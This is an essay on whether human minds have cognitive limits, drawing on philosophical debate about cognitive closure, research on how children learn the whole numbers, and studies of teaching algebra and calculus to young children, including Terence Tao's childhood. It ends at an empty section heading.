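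Edward describes a case that bears on Dennett's point about sentences. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns, and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board. They use only ideas the child already has, such as a king and a move, but the child cannot follow. Tests show that the child will never be able to follow such explanations, except in simple positions. Edward uses the case to defend the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that any truth stated in another language can also be stated in ours. Edward argues that even if Davidson is right, we might still fail to understand the translation. For the same reason, someone may understand every word in an explanation and still not understand the explanation.

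Dennett asked for a real example of a creature that understands a question but not its answer. The child also seems to fit, but Edward merely stipulates that the child will never understand. A real child could write out every line of play and check them one at a time, and might eventually see the idea behind the attack.

Even Chomsky's rat has something like a question. A hungry rat in a maze is presumably trying to find food, and it keeps taking wrong turns. It has a practical problem, though it could never state the problem in terms of prime numbers. So a mind can be aware of a difficulty without having the concept that would resolve it, which is roughly how McGinn describes humans thinking about consciousness.

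### Questions that nobody can ask

In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, Erhan Demircioglu (2016) defends McGinn's comparison by separating two kinds of closure. A mind has linguistic closure when it cannot grasp a property because it cannot understand questions about it. Some ways of grasping the world do not depend on understanding questions, and a mind that lacks one of these has non-linguistic closure. Dennett himself allows that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that a dog cannot. Neither animal has language, so it is hard to attribute the dog's failure to an inability to understand questions. If a mind can fall short for reasons unrelated to questions, the human ability to ask them does not protect us from falling short in the same way.

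Demircioglu adds that it takes very little to understand a question. Someone who knows no physics can ask, "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space–time'?", but that shows hardly anything about whether they could follow the answer. He also points out that Kriegel concedes more than the objection suggests, since he agrees that an evolved mind can't be presumed immune to every kind of ignorance in principle.

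The defence works less well for mathematics than for the general claim. Evidence from people whose cultures lack number words suggests that even counting depends on words or something similar. A chimpanzee's inability to do calculus is therefore probably at least partly a case of linguistic closure. Dennett's and Kriegel's objection still applies to that kind of closure, and humans already have the language that chimpanzees lack.

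McGinn later gave another answer to the objection in the essay *Interrogative Closure*. He argues that understanding the questions we ask is no evidence about whether there are others we can't ask. An animal might wonder what the sun is but be unable to ask what explains its movements, and humans may likewise be unable to form some questions about nature. McGinn calls this extreme interrogative closure. In the moderate form, a mind can ask something close to the right question, but only in a confused way, like a child who asks, "Why doesn't Tuesday follow Sunday?" McGinn suspects that our questions about mind and brain are like this.

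Here McGinn moves closer to Kriegel. In 1989 he held that people could recognise the problem of consciousness but be unable to solve it. In the later essay he thinks we may fail to find the answer partly because we can't formulate the question properly, and Kriegel had argued that these two limits are connected.

Some confused questions in mathematics later became clear. In 1638 Galileo noticed that every whole number can be paired with its square, which makes the squares seem as numerous as the whole numbers, although most whole numbers are not squares. He concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. In the 1870s Georg Cantor treated two infinite collections as equal in size when their members can be paired off exactly. This let people ask whether a line has more points than there are whole numbers, and Cantor proved that it does. Mathematicians had lacked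 a clear way to ask this for more than two centuries, but students now learn it early in university. So if people cannot yet ask a question, that is poor evidence that they never could. McGinn raises the possibility of a question that would never become clear to us, but he admits that such a limit "never announces itself", so the possibility is as hard to support as it is to refute.

### Correct theories that never feel right

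McGinn relies heavily on how baffling consciousness seems. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish two ways a theory might be out of reach. People are representationally closed to part of the world if they can't in principle produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can't in principle grasp it intuitively, whether or not they possess it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that bafflement is evidence of psychological closure, not representational closure.

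How intuitive a theory is doesn't show whether it is accurate. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy's system, with the sun circling the earth, is easy to picture but false. Quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things, describes particles that can be in two places at once. Nobody finds this intuitive, but physicists use the theory's equations to make very accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry cite a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman: "If you think you understand quantum mechanics, you don't understand quantum mechanics." Boudry (2017), in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, takes this to mean that people understand the quantum world in the sense that they can describe it accurately, but not in the sense that they grasp it intuitively.

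A student can learn to calculate how likely a quantum particle is to reach a detector, even in new arrangements, and still have no picture of what the particle is doing. Suppose the particle can reach the detector by two routes. Quantum mechanics gives each route a number called an amplitude, and the chance of the particle arriving is the square of their sum. If one amplitude is ½ and the other is −½, the sum is 0 and the particle never arrives. Blocking either route makes arrival more likely, because the remaining amplitude is ½ or −½ and its square is ¼, so the particle arrives a quarter of the time.

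According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn slides from one kind of closure to the other. In a 1993 book, he writes that it is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of consciousness arising from matter, and that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". These remarks describe how the problem feels, but he concludes that humans can't reach the true scientific theory. To support that conclusion, he would have to show that no present or future research could find the theory, and Vlerick and Boudry say that he does not try. They also note that McGinn counts modern physics as within human reach, however strange it seems.

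The charge is fair against McGinn's descriptions of bewilderment, but less fair against his 1989 argument that perception and introspection can't supply the missing concept. That argument is about how people form concepts, and it could be right even if nobody felt bewildered. Vlerick and Boudry say that they have refuted one argument for closure, and have not shown that humans have no limits.

Understanding a proof, in the sense that matters, means being able to explain, use and rebuild it. This falls somewhere between their two kinds. It requires more than possessing a correct theory but doesn't require a feeling that everything fits, so a physicist who can derive and extend quantum mechanics understands a great deal of it even without that feeling. Losing the feeling may therefore matter little in mathematics, but losing the ability to explain and extend a result would be a real loss, even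 if the result were still recorded and known to be true.

### How far the argument reaches into mathematics

Demircioglu compares McGinn's argument to one by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid thought that other planets might have life because they resemble the earth in some ways. The sun lights them, for example, and some have moons. Such an argument can make an idea worth taking seriously, but it can't identify which planet to examine. The comparison with animals gives about as much support to the idea that humans have limits. Every other mind we know of seems to have them, and neither language nor the ability to ask questions proves that ours is an exception, so it is reasonable to conclude that limits in principle are possible.

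The argument gives no example of an idea that humans can't understand. Vlerick notes that neither Fodor nor Chomsky claims to know which truths those are. McGinn does name examples, including consciousness, free will and the self, but they come from philosophy, and his reasons for choosing them don't apply to mathematics. His argument about consciousness depends on people forming their concepts from perception and introspection. In the same paper, he says that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to either, and he uses them to suggest how a mind without this limitation might think.

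His later account of human thought supports the same conclusion. As Vlerick reports it, McGinn holds that people understand a subject by breaking it into simple elements and finding the rules for combining them. He thinks this method is poorly suited to consciousness and free will, but he gives mathematics as an example of a subject it suits. If McGinn is right about how we think, mathematics is one of the subjects least likely to contain an idea that humans could never grasp. Someone who believes that a particular theorem or concept is beyond us would need evidence specific to it, such as capable people failing to understand it after long and varied teaching.

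## How children come to understand the whole numbers

Most three-year-olds can't hand over seven blocks when asked, even after adults have counted toys, stairs and fingers with them for a year or more. If capable people failed to grasp an idea after such long and varied teaching, that would be evidence that the idea was beyond them, and by that test the number seven looks beyond these children. Yet a year or two later, they find the task easy. Psychologists have studied this change very closely and still disagree about what the child gains.

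### Reciting to ten and knowing only "one"

*Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (2026) gives the example of Emma, aged two and a half, who counts her three crackers correctly. When her father then asks for two of them, she hands him all three.

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Karen Wynn developed a test of which number words a child understands. A researcher puts a pile of toy fish in front of a child and asks for one, then raises the number by one after each correct answer and lowers it by one after each mistake. Researchers usually say that a child knows a number word if the child gives the right amount at least two times out of three. Wynn found that children could be divided into "counters", who counted out the fish they needed, and "grabbers", who could give one, two or perhaps three fish but took a handful for any larger number. When asked for four, some grabbers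 handed over five fish and could then count them correctly, but they often couldn't fix the mistake when the researcher said she had wanted four.

Studies repeatedly find that children go through the same stages. *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019) reports that middle-class American children can recite to about ten shortly after they turn two. At first they know the meaning only of "one". Pepperberg and Carey say that children learn "two" about nine months later. They learn "three" a few months after that, and then sometimes "four". Between the ages of about three and a half and four, they start to count out any number they can recite. Unlike the chimpanzee Ai, they do not seem to need separate lessons for five, six and seven.

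*Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* (Wege, Bourque and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 210 studies of more than 15,000 children, mostly aged two to five, and found some reasons to doubt that the last step is as sudden as it looks. Most researchers treat a child who can give five or six objects as having learned the counting principle, and many never ask for more. Researchers who did ask found children who could give five but not six or seven. The wording also affects the results, because more children pass if the researcher asks them to count and check. *Counting, Cardinality and Conservation in Autistic Children* (2026) still describes the step as an almost sudden leap, but some children may keep learning one number at a time for a while.

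Almost 90% of the studies in the review took place in North America or Europe. However, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues reported in 2014 on children of the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian rainforest. These children learned the first three or four number words one by one and then learned how counting works, just as American children do, but considerably later. A child who is years behind American children may therefore be going through the same stages.

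### Counting correctly without knowing why it works

A child who counts out seven fish may only be following a routine. In one experiment that Carey and Barner describe, children shared 15 sweets equally among three people. They counted one person's share and then had to say how many sweets the others had. Most five-year-olds succeeded, but four-year-olds, who can generally count correctly, failed. The younger children could deal out equal shares and count to five, but they did not see that equal shares must have the same number.

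Children are also slow to connect counting with adding one. When children who have recently learned to count out sets know that a box holds four toys and see someone put in one more, about half can't say that there are now five. *Starting small* finds that children can work out the answer for some numbers before others. They may know that five and one more is six, but not that twenty-five and one more is twenty-six, even though they say "twenty-five, twenty-six" whenever they count that far.

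Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, tested whether 100 children aged four to seven could add one to every number they could count to, and whether they accepted that every number, however large, has another after it. Children did not manage either until they were about five and a half or six, roughly two years after they had learned to count sets accurately. A child who thinks that numbers might run out has not yet understood the whole numbers, so children take more than three years to understand them after they start reciting them at two.

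Whether a lesson helps depends on what the child already knows. Carey and Barner report that researchers trained two groups of children on the link between the next number word and one more object. Both groups started with equally poor scores, but only one could already count out sets, and only that group improved with training. Anyone who had taught only the other group might have concluded that the idea was too hard for children of that age, when they actually lacked an earlier step.

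### Building a number from a list of words

The psychologist Susan Carey developed the best-known explanation of how children get from the list to the concept. It starts with the two inborn systems that humans share with other animals, neither of which can represent exactly seven. The system for rough amounts works like a line that grows longer as the amount increases. It can represent ten as more than five, but a line has no "next" length, so the system cannot represent the step from seven to eight. The other system tracks individual items, but only a few at a time. Infants who see someone hide toys in a box will search until they have found them all, but only if there were no more than three.

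On Carey's account, children get past both systems by memorising a list of number words before knowing what most of them mean. At first, a child knows only that "seven" comes after "six" and before "eight", just as G has a place in the alphabet song. Meanwhile, the child learns what the first few words mean from small sets. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes Carey's suggestion that a child may connect "two" with a remembered pair such as Mommy and Daddy, and "three" with Mommy, Daddy and me.

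The child can then notice, as the parrot Alex apparently did, that each step along the familiar part of the list matches one more thing in the set. If the child guesses that the pattern continues, "four" must mean one more than three, and "seven", until then a placeholder, gets its meaning from its position in the list. The word now stands for something that neither inborn system could represent.

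Some psychologists think that number words get their meaning from the sense of rough amounts instead. Carey and Barner describe an experiment that counts against this. Sixty children who had recently learned to count out sets saw pairs of pictures, such as one of ten animals and one of twenty, and all of them learned to pick the one showing "ten". When the researchers replaced the pictures with new animals in new arrangements, the children were right only 52% of the time with ten and twenty, and 50% with ten and thirty. They could easily see which picture had more animals, but they had not taken "ten" to be the name of a rough amount.

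Studies of bilingual children help separate understanding of counting from knowledge of number words. Marchand, Schoener and colleagues (2026), in *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children*, describe earlier work in which children who were still learning the first few number words were at different stages in their two languages about two-thirds of the time. A child might know "two" in English but not in Spanish. But children who had learned to count out sets in one language could generally do it in the other. Marchand and colleagues then tested 66 children who could do this in both languages. These children were still better at naming the number of dots in small groups in the language they could count higher in. So children learn the small number words separately in each language, but their understanding of how to use counting carries over.

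The two-year delay that Cheung and colleagues found is a problem for Carey's original account, in which children gain the insight about "one more" when they start counting out sets. Carey and Barner now think that children first master counting as a procedure and then discover the logic behind it by using it repeatedly. They leave open whether children understand anything new when they first count out sets, or have only learned another routine.

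Others disagree about where the concept comes from. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, contrasts Carey's view that whole numbers are a product of culture with Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman's view that they are a product of evolution. Spelke rejects both sides' assumption that counting is central to number, and thinks that learning a natural language is what matters.

### Adults who have no word for seven

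If the word list provides the concept, adults who never learned such a list should lack a concept of exact large numbers. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes with larger rows once the objects were hidden. The Munduruku, also of Brazil, have number words only up to about five. Pierre Pica and colleagues found in 2004 that Munduruku speakers could estimate, compare and add large groups of dots about as well as French speakers, but had trouble with exact subtraction with numbers larger than four or five.

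These people may have had little use for exact numbers. Nicaraguan home signers do have a use for them. They are deaf adults who never learned a standard sign language and communicate with gestures they invented, but they have jobs, handle money and live among people who count. This was not enough to give them the concept of exact numbers. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported that when home signers held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, the number of fingers was often slightly wrong for sets larger than three.

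Growing up without a full language may impair more than a person's knowledge of number words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) found that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who came to language late did worse even with small quantities. This poses a difficulty for Carey's account, which holds that infants can track small sets before they have any language.

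Adults who lack exact numbers may still be able to learn them. Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas tested 30 deaf Nicaraguan adults who differed in how well they could count. They concluded in 2011 that people need a memorised sequence of number symbols to keep track of exact quantities, and that people in a society that counts can gain this ability as adults. This matters for interpreting the research on children, whose brains are still growing. If only children ever learned exact numbers, brain growth might be the main cause, and an adult who lacked a concept would have little hope of gaining it.

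A whole population can therefore lack an idea for generations and still be able, in principle, to learn it. The deaf adults could learn from people who already had the idea, but the first people to have it must have developed it without a teacher. Carey and Barner think that our ancestors began with tallies, matching objects one by one with fingers, toes, stones or beads. Some number words still reflect this history. In dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for five translates as "one-hand", ten as "hands-be-finish" and twenty as "feet-be-finish".

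### Fran, Jan and the numbers that loop

On Carey's account, a child looks at the first few numbers and guesses how the rest continue. In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue that the first few numbers give the child too little evidence for that guess. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite to nine and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both work out that the next word in the list stands for one more object. Fran then learns the usual English words, while Jan learns a list that starts again after nine, so that Jan says there are "none" when there are ten cookies, "one" when there are eleven, and "one" again when there are twenty-one.

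Jan follows the rule, since she moves on to the next word in her list whenever someone adds a cookie. But her system has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock, and the whole numbers never end. Both girls follow the rule and only one ends up with the whole numbers, so following the rule can't be enough to learn them.

Rips and colleagues think the problem here is more specific than the general risk that any guess about how a pattern continues could be wrong. When the twins first work out the rule, they are not choosing between Fran's list and Jan's, because neither twin has learned what comes after "nine". For them, "the next word" has no definite meaning beyond that point.

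Three further conditions would fix the meaning:

1. The sequence has a first number, which never comes after any other number. This rules out Jan's circle.
2. Two different numbers never have the same next number. This rules out a list that goes from one to nine and then loops back to five, since both four and nine would be followed by five.
3. The sequence contains nothing that you can't reach by starting at the first number and repeatedly moving to the next.

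Mathematicians use these conditions to define the whole numbers. Rips and colleagues therefore argue that a child who knew all three would already have the concept and would not need to make Carey's guess. Le Corre and Carey (2007) accept part of the objection, agreeing that a finite list represents only some of the whole numbers.

Real children may get the rest from the way number words are built. In *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?*, Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) tested 86 English-speaking children aged three to six, more than half of whom could not count to twenty. The researchers taught them a made-up way of counting that went "eighteen, nineteen, blicky", and asked questions such as what comes after "blicky-seven". The children could not have memorised the answers, but they were right 42.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for ordinary English numbers.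 About a fifth never gave a correct answer for the invented numbers, but many of the children had a rule for continuing the list beyond the part they had learned by heart.

Such a rule, which the twins lacked, lets a child work out what comes after even an unfamiliar number. Sullivan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which children who were better at this sort of counting were more likely to believe that numbers never end. But the rule that takes a child from "blicky-seven" to "blicky-eight" does not cover what happens after the last ten, and children also learn lists that loop, such as the days of the week. Rips and colleagues could also accept the result, because they had already said that children must learn to continue the list from any point. They objected that Carey's account took this ability for granted. In *From numerical concepts to concepts of number* (2008), they doubt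 that infants' sense of quantity leads to the whole numbers at all, and suggest that children may instead start from general principles that apply to every number.

### Can anyone learn a more powerful concept?

Jerry Fodor, who believed that human minds are bounded, made an argument in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought* that would rule out Carey's account. He held that learning a concept means guessing what it is and checking the guess against examples. Suppose someone is learning the invented word "flurp", which applies to green triangles. They must guess that "flurp" means "green and triangular", but they can only do this if they can already think about green things and triangles. They have learned a new word for something they could already have thought. Fodor concluded that learning can never give a mind concepts it could not already express, and that if children do end up with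 a more powerful set of concepts, the cause must be something other than learning, such as the growth of the brain.

The counting principle seems to fit this argument. To guess that each next word means one more object, a child must already have some idea of "next", "one more" and "each". The objection from Rips and colleagues adds to the difficulty, because a child who had to guess the three conditions would also need to be able to think of them.

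Carey replies that a child can learn the word "seven" without first being able to state its meaning. At first the word has only a place in the counting list, and it gets its meaning later. *How to grow a self* describes Carey's theory as one in which a learner recombines existing concepts into new, more powerful ones. Fodor would object that the learner could already have expressed any concept that only combines old ones.

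*The compositional nature of number concepts* (2025) describes a computer model of learning to count, developed by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman. The model builds possible meanings for number words by combining a fixed set of basic operations, much like a programming language. It starts with separate rules for small sets and later finds a single rule that works for every set. Under this rule, the word for one object is "one". For a larger set, the model sets one object aside, finds the word for the objects that are left, and gives the next word in the list. With three objects, it sets aside one and then another, which leaves one object. The word for that is "one", so the word for two objects is the next in the list, "two", and the word for three is "three".

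The model could express this rule from the start, which supports Fodor. But until it found the rule, it could not name larger sets. Carey is right that neither of the inborn number systems contains anything like this rule. Fodor's and Carey's claims are compatible if children also have some general logic that they can combine with a list of words. Carey and Barner themselves mention a model that builds whole numbers from sets, a word list and logic. Fodor and Carey would still disagree about whether to call the result a new concept or a new combination.

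If Fodor is right, the concepts an adult could ever learn are fixed by the ones they start with, apart from any changes in the brain itself. But there could still be infinitely many of them, just as a programming language with a few basic commands can express infinitely many programs, and the model's short rule works for sets of any size. So we can't tell from Fodor's argument which ideas, if any, are beyond humans. We would need to know what the basic concepts are and which ideas can't be built from them. An adult who has failed to understand something for years might already have the concepts they need but not yet have combined them in the right way, like the model before it found its rule.

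If Carey is right, the stock is not fixed, because people can extend it with new systems of symbols. Carey thinks this process explains how children learn to count and many other changes in people's concepts. If so, what adults can understand depends partly on which symbols they have, and someone else could supply new ones, as parents do when they teach a child to recite numbers. The objection from Rips and colleagues does not settle the matter, because it would stand whether the three conditions were inborn or learned.

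Even on Carey's view, new symbols might not be enough. Children could make sense of the list of number words because they already understood "one", "two" and "three" and could compare those meanings with the order of the words. If a mathematical idea had no simple cases to grasp first, a person might memorise all its symbols and never learn what they meant.

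## Teaching advanced mathematics to young children

Children learn to count by first understanding "one", "two" and "three" and then working out how the list continues. Algebra and calculus may also have simple cases, which a teacher could perhaps introduce years before secondary school, unless young children can't yet reason in the way these subjects require. Psychologists have argued about this since at least 1960, and several have tried teaching these subjects early in classrooms.

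### Piaget's stages and Bruner's hypothesis

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children's reasoning develops through stages in a fixed order. From about seven, in the stage of "concrete operations", children can reason logically about things they can see and handle. At about eleven or twelve, they reach "formal operations" and start to reason about abstract statements, including ones they don't believe. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational requires this kind of reasoning because it starts from a false assumption. On Piaget's account, an ordinary eight-year-old might manage the arithmetic but would not follow the argument.

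Age is only a rough guide to a student's developmental stage. *Secondary School Mathematics from a Piagetian Point of View* (1974) describes secondary school students as working at the concrete level, the formal level or both.

Piaget inferred the stages from children's answers to simple questions. In one experiment he lined up two rods, and a young child agreed that they were equal in length. When he slid one of them along, the child said that one rod was now longer. Piaget concluded that young children don't understand that a rod keeps its length when it moves. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected in 1966 that to a small child "longer" may mean "the one that sticks out", which would make the answer correct. The same answer could therefore come from a child who needs the word explained or from one who needs to grow older before they can reason about length.

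The American psychologist Jerome Bruner thought schools waste time by waiting for children to be ready. *Bruner* (2021), a summary of his ideas, quotes his hypothesis from *The Process of Education* (1960) that any child, at any stage, can learn any subject in "some intellectually honest form". Pupils would then return to the subject at harder and harder levels, in what he called a spiral curriculum.

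Whether the hypothesis is true depends on which forms count as honest. Bruner's *Pentru o teorie a instruirii* (the Romanian edition of *Toward a Theory of Instruction*) describes three ways to represent an idea, through actions, pictures and symbols. A small child who moves away from the middle of a seesaw to make their end go down is acting on the principle of the lever. An older child can draw a balance beam or hang rings on a model of one, and later state the principle in words or mathematics.

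But a chimpanzee could probably learn to use a seesaw too. If using one were enough to understand the law of the lever, hardly any idea would be out of reach for apes or children. Someone who understands the law can explain why the beam balances and predict new cases, such as two rings six notches from the middle balancing three rings four notches away on the other side. Riding a seesaw can introduce a child to the idea, but a child can ride one for years without coming to understand the law.

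### Squares made of wooden blocks

Bruner and the mathematician Zoltan Dienes tested the hypothesis on quadratic expressions, which contain x² and are usually taught in secondary school. They gave a small group of eight-year-olds flat wooden blocks in three shapes. The largest was a square with sides of length x, so its area was x². The second was a strip x long and 1 wide, with an area of x, and the third was a small square with sides of length 1. The children had to build bigger squares from these blocks.

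To make each side longer by 1, a child puts one strip along the right-hand side, another along the bottom, and a small square in the gap at the corner.

| | x | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | large square, x² | strip, x |
| **1** | strip, x | small square, 1 |

The new square has sides of length x + 1. It is made of one large square, two strips and one small square, so its area is (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1. The next square has sides of length x + 2 and uses four strips and four small squares, because (x + 2)² = x² + 4x + 4. The one after that uses six strips and nine small squares. A child who has built these three may notice the pattern and predict that the next will use eight strips and sixteen small squares.

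A child who can predict the next square has not yet proved that the pattern always holds. To prove it, the child has to see that making the sides longer by any number n takes n strips along each of two sides and leaves an n-by-n gap, which gives (x + n)² = x² + 2nx + n². The child also has to realise that wooden blocks of any other length would have worked. The blocks make both points easy to see, but a child can build every square correctly without noticing either.

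Blocks are also limited to three dimensions, so they can show what (x + 1)³ contains but not what (x + 1)⁴ does. A pupil who can multiply out brackets can expand (x + 1)⁴ in a few lines. Bruner accepted that someone who is good with symbols can skip the actions and pictures, but warned that they may then have no images to fall back on when the symbols don't solve a problem.

Bruner presented the lessons as support for the hypothesis, but he and Dienes were judging their own teaching of a few children. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that visiting reformers often do well in classrooms because they have no power over the children, who relax and play freely. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary lessons would go as well. It is a weaker reason to doubt that eight-year-olds can understand quadratics at all, since if even a few did so in ideal conditions, their age did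 not rule it out.

### Letters before numbers

The Soviet psychologist Vasily Davydov designed a primary school curriculum that starts with algebra. Schmittau and Morris (2004) explain in *The Development of Algebra in the Elementary Mathematics Curriculum of V.V. Davydov* that most courses present algebra as a generalisation of arithmetic. Davydov's pupils instead begin by comparing quantities such as lengths, areas and weights, and arithmetic comes later as an application of what they have learned.

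A child might compare two strips of paper and call their lengths A and B. If the first is longer, then A > B. Cutting a piece of length C off the longer strip makes the two match, so A − C = B, and putting it back shows that A = B + C. These statements contain no numbers and would be true of any two strips of different lengths.

This looks like abstract reasoning at an age when Piaget thought children were incapable of it. But the letters stand for strips of paper on the table, so Piaget could reply that the reasoning is still concrete. He would have more trouble explaining a child who had never seen the strips, knew only that A = B + C, and could say why A must be greater than B.

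American pupils who followed the curriculum for three years struggled at first but could eventually solve problems at high-school level. It was also hard to teach. In a six-year project to adapt it for schools in Portland, Maine, training the teachers and reworking the materials took four years (Moxhay, 2008). When young children fail to learn algebra in an ordinary school, the cause may be their teachers' preparation rather than their age.

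### Three years of early algebra

Maria Blanton, an American researcher in mathematics education, and her colleagues have run the largest tests of early algebra. They began with a small study, *The Development of Children's Algebraic Thinking* (Blanton, Stephens and colleagues, 2015), which compared 39 third graders who had algebra lessons with 67 who had their usual mathematics lessons. *Growth in Children's Understanding of Generalizing and Representing Mathematical Structure and Relationships* (Blanton, Isler-Baykal and colleagues, 2019), a later study of grades 3 to 5, found that pupils who had algebra lessons did better in every grade. But the researchers had not assigned these pupils to the two groups at random, so the groups might have differed from the start.

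Blanton, Stroud and colleagues removed that doubt with a randomised trial in 46 schools, reported in *Does Early Algebra Matter?* (2019). The trial involved 3,208 pupils in North Carolina, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *The Impact of a Teacher-Led Early Algebra Intervention on Children's Algebra-Readiness* (2014). In half of the schools, the children's usual teachers gave about twenty one-hour algebra lessons a year in grades 3, 4 and 5, when pupils are roughly eight to eleven. These children pulled ahead of pupils in the other schools in the first year and kept their lead for the next two, including those in schools with many poor families.

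*Sixth-Grade Students' Retention of Early Algebra Understandings after an Elementary Grades Intervention* (Stephens, Stroud and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of testing 1,455 of the pupils again a year after the lessons ended. Some of the questions were about a boy seating guests at desks, two to a desk. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Grade 5, algebra lessons | Grade 5, usual lessons | Grade 6, algebra lessons | Grade 6, usual lessons |
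|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap in 7 + 3 = __ + 4 | 85 | 67 | 83 | 71 |
| Say how many guests fit at 100 desks | 84 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Write the rule for any number of desks, using letters | 61 | 27 | 48 | 32 |
| Explain why three odd numbers always add up to an odd number | 23 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| All questions set in both years | 53 | 33 | 48 | 38 |

Most fifth graders could work out that 100 desks seat 200 guests, whether or not they had learned any algebra. Algebra lessons made much more difference to whether they could write a rule for any number of desks. Pupils who had the lessons were more likely to write the rule correctly in letters than in words, and only 35% got it right in words.

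After three years of algebra lessons, more than three-quarters of the pupils could not prove a general statement, although such a proof can require no letters and no advanced mathematics. For example, many children will say that three odd numbers add up to an odd number because 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, but one example doesn't prove this for all odd numbers. A general argument might be that any odd number of things can be put into pairs with one left over. Three odd numbers leave three things over, and two of these make another pair, so one is always left.

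Among pupils who had the algebra lessons, the share who could give a general argument fell from 23% in fifth grade to 12% a year later. Among those who never had the lessons, it fell from 10% to 8%. Piaget's supporters could attribute the low fifth-grade figures to age, since ten- and eleven-year-olds are only just reaching the age of formal reasoning, but more of the pupils should have reached it a year later. Stephens and colleagues note that school curricula pay little attention to this kind of argument, so the pupils went a year without practice, and growing older did not make up for that.

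The researchers wrote the test around the ideas in their own lessons, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would on another test. But the pupils had only about sixty hours of algebra over three years, so we can't infer from their scores how much children of this age could learn at most.

### What a five-year-old can learn of calculus

In 2014 The Atlantic's *5-Year-Olds Can Learn Calculus* described how Maria Droujkova teaches mathematics through play. Her pupils make fractals, patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller sizes. They tape two mirrors together like the covers of a book to see endless reflections, and pretend to use a "function box" that turns one object into another. Droujkova says this is not calculus as colleges teach it, and she doesn't expect five-year-olds to solve equations. In Boing Boing's *Thoughts on teaching calculus to five-year-olds* (2014), she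 reports that readers asked whether activities without formulas should count as calculus.

Dienes's blocks help show which part is missing. Suppose the sides of a square grow from x to x + h, where h is small. The area grows by two strips, each x long and h wide, and a corner square of area h², for a total of 2xh + h². Dividing by h gives the area gained per unit of extra length, 2x + h. If x is 5, this is 10.1 when h is 0.1 and 10.01 when h is 0.01. As h shrinks, the result approaches 10, or 2x in general, which is the rate of change of x².

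A child who has built squares from blocks could probably see that the corner matters less and less as the strips get thinner. Saying exactly what "closer and closer" means is harder. The result never reaches 2x, because h can't be zero, but we can get as close to 2x as we like by making h small enough. Mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they precisely defined this idea, which is called a limit. So five-year-olds can play with some ideas from calculus, such as functions and endless repetition, but the headline is wrong if it means they can learn the subject.

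Droujkova argues that some simple mathematics, such as memorising multiplication tables, is hard for children because it overloads memory and attention. Other activities, such as using the function box, involve more complex ideas but are easy to start. If that is right, a child who is bad at sums may be able to grasp ideas that schools teach much later.

Older children may get further. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Can fifth graders do calculus?*, Jason and Sandy Roberts describe coaching their son's school mathematics team. The ten-year-olds kept asking when they would learn calculus, and the couple say that when Jason taught them some, they learned it. The Robertses give no test results, and children on a mathematics team are not typical.

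### Terence Tao at seven

The childhood of Terence Tao, now a leading mathematician, is much better documented. *Terence Tao* (Clements, 1984) describes three visits to the family's home in Adelaide. Ken Clements, who had long studied gifted children, first tested Tao the day before his eighth birthday and found him reading a book called *Calculus*. Tao scored 60 out of 60 on a test where an average student in the last year of school would score 53.

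Clements asked Tao for the turning point of the curve y = x² + x. In about twenty seconds, he wrote down the rate of change, 2x + 1, and found that the curve turns where x is −½ and y is −¼. He had not started calculus at school, but he could apply its rules and understood the first principles behind them.

He soon filled the gaps in his knowledge. At the first visit he could define a group, a basic structure in university algebra, but did not know what a field was. At the second visit, five weeks later, he correctly showed that a set of numbers was a field. He could not integrate 1/(1 − x²) at that visit, even when Clements mentioned the method of partial fractions, but within another four weeks he had used the method on a harder problem in his exercise book.

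Tao was less impressive when a task called for proof. Clements showed him sequences in which each number is the sum of the squares of the previous number's digits. Starting from 7, the sequence goes 49, 97, 130, 10 and 1, while starting from 2 leads to a loop that never reaches 1. Tao said every whole number would do one or the other, which is true, but he offered no proof and did not seem to have considered numbers with more than one digit. A proof needs only arithmetic. Any number with three or more digits is followed by a smaller one, so every sequence eventually drops below 100, which leaves 99 starting numbers to check.

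Tao's case shows that it is possible to understand calculus at seven. But it doesn't refute Piaget's stages, because Tao may have gone through them early. When he was six, a psychologist estimated his mental age at 14. We also can't infer from his case what a typical seven-year-old could learn. Clements had given the same test to many very bright primary-school children, and none had scored above 57.

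Tao's upbringing was unusual too. His mother had a degree in physics and mathematics, and he often read mathematics textbooks for three or four hours after school. We can't tell from one case how much he owed to this and how much to an exceptional brain. Clements noticed that he picked up abstract ideas quickly without needing concrete examples, so the way he learned may not suit other children.

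### Is an adult more like the child or the chimpanzee?

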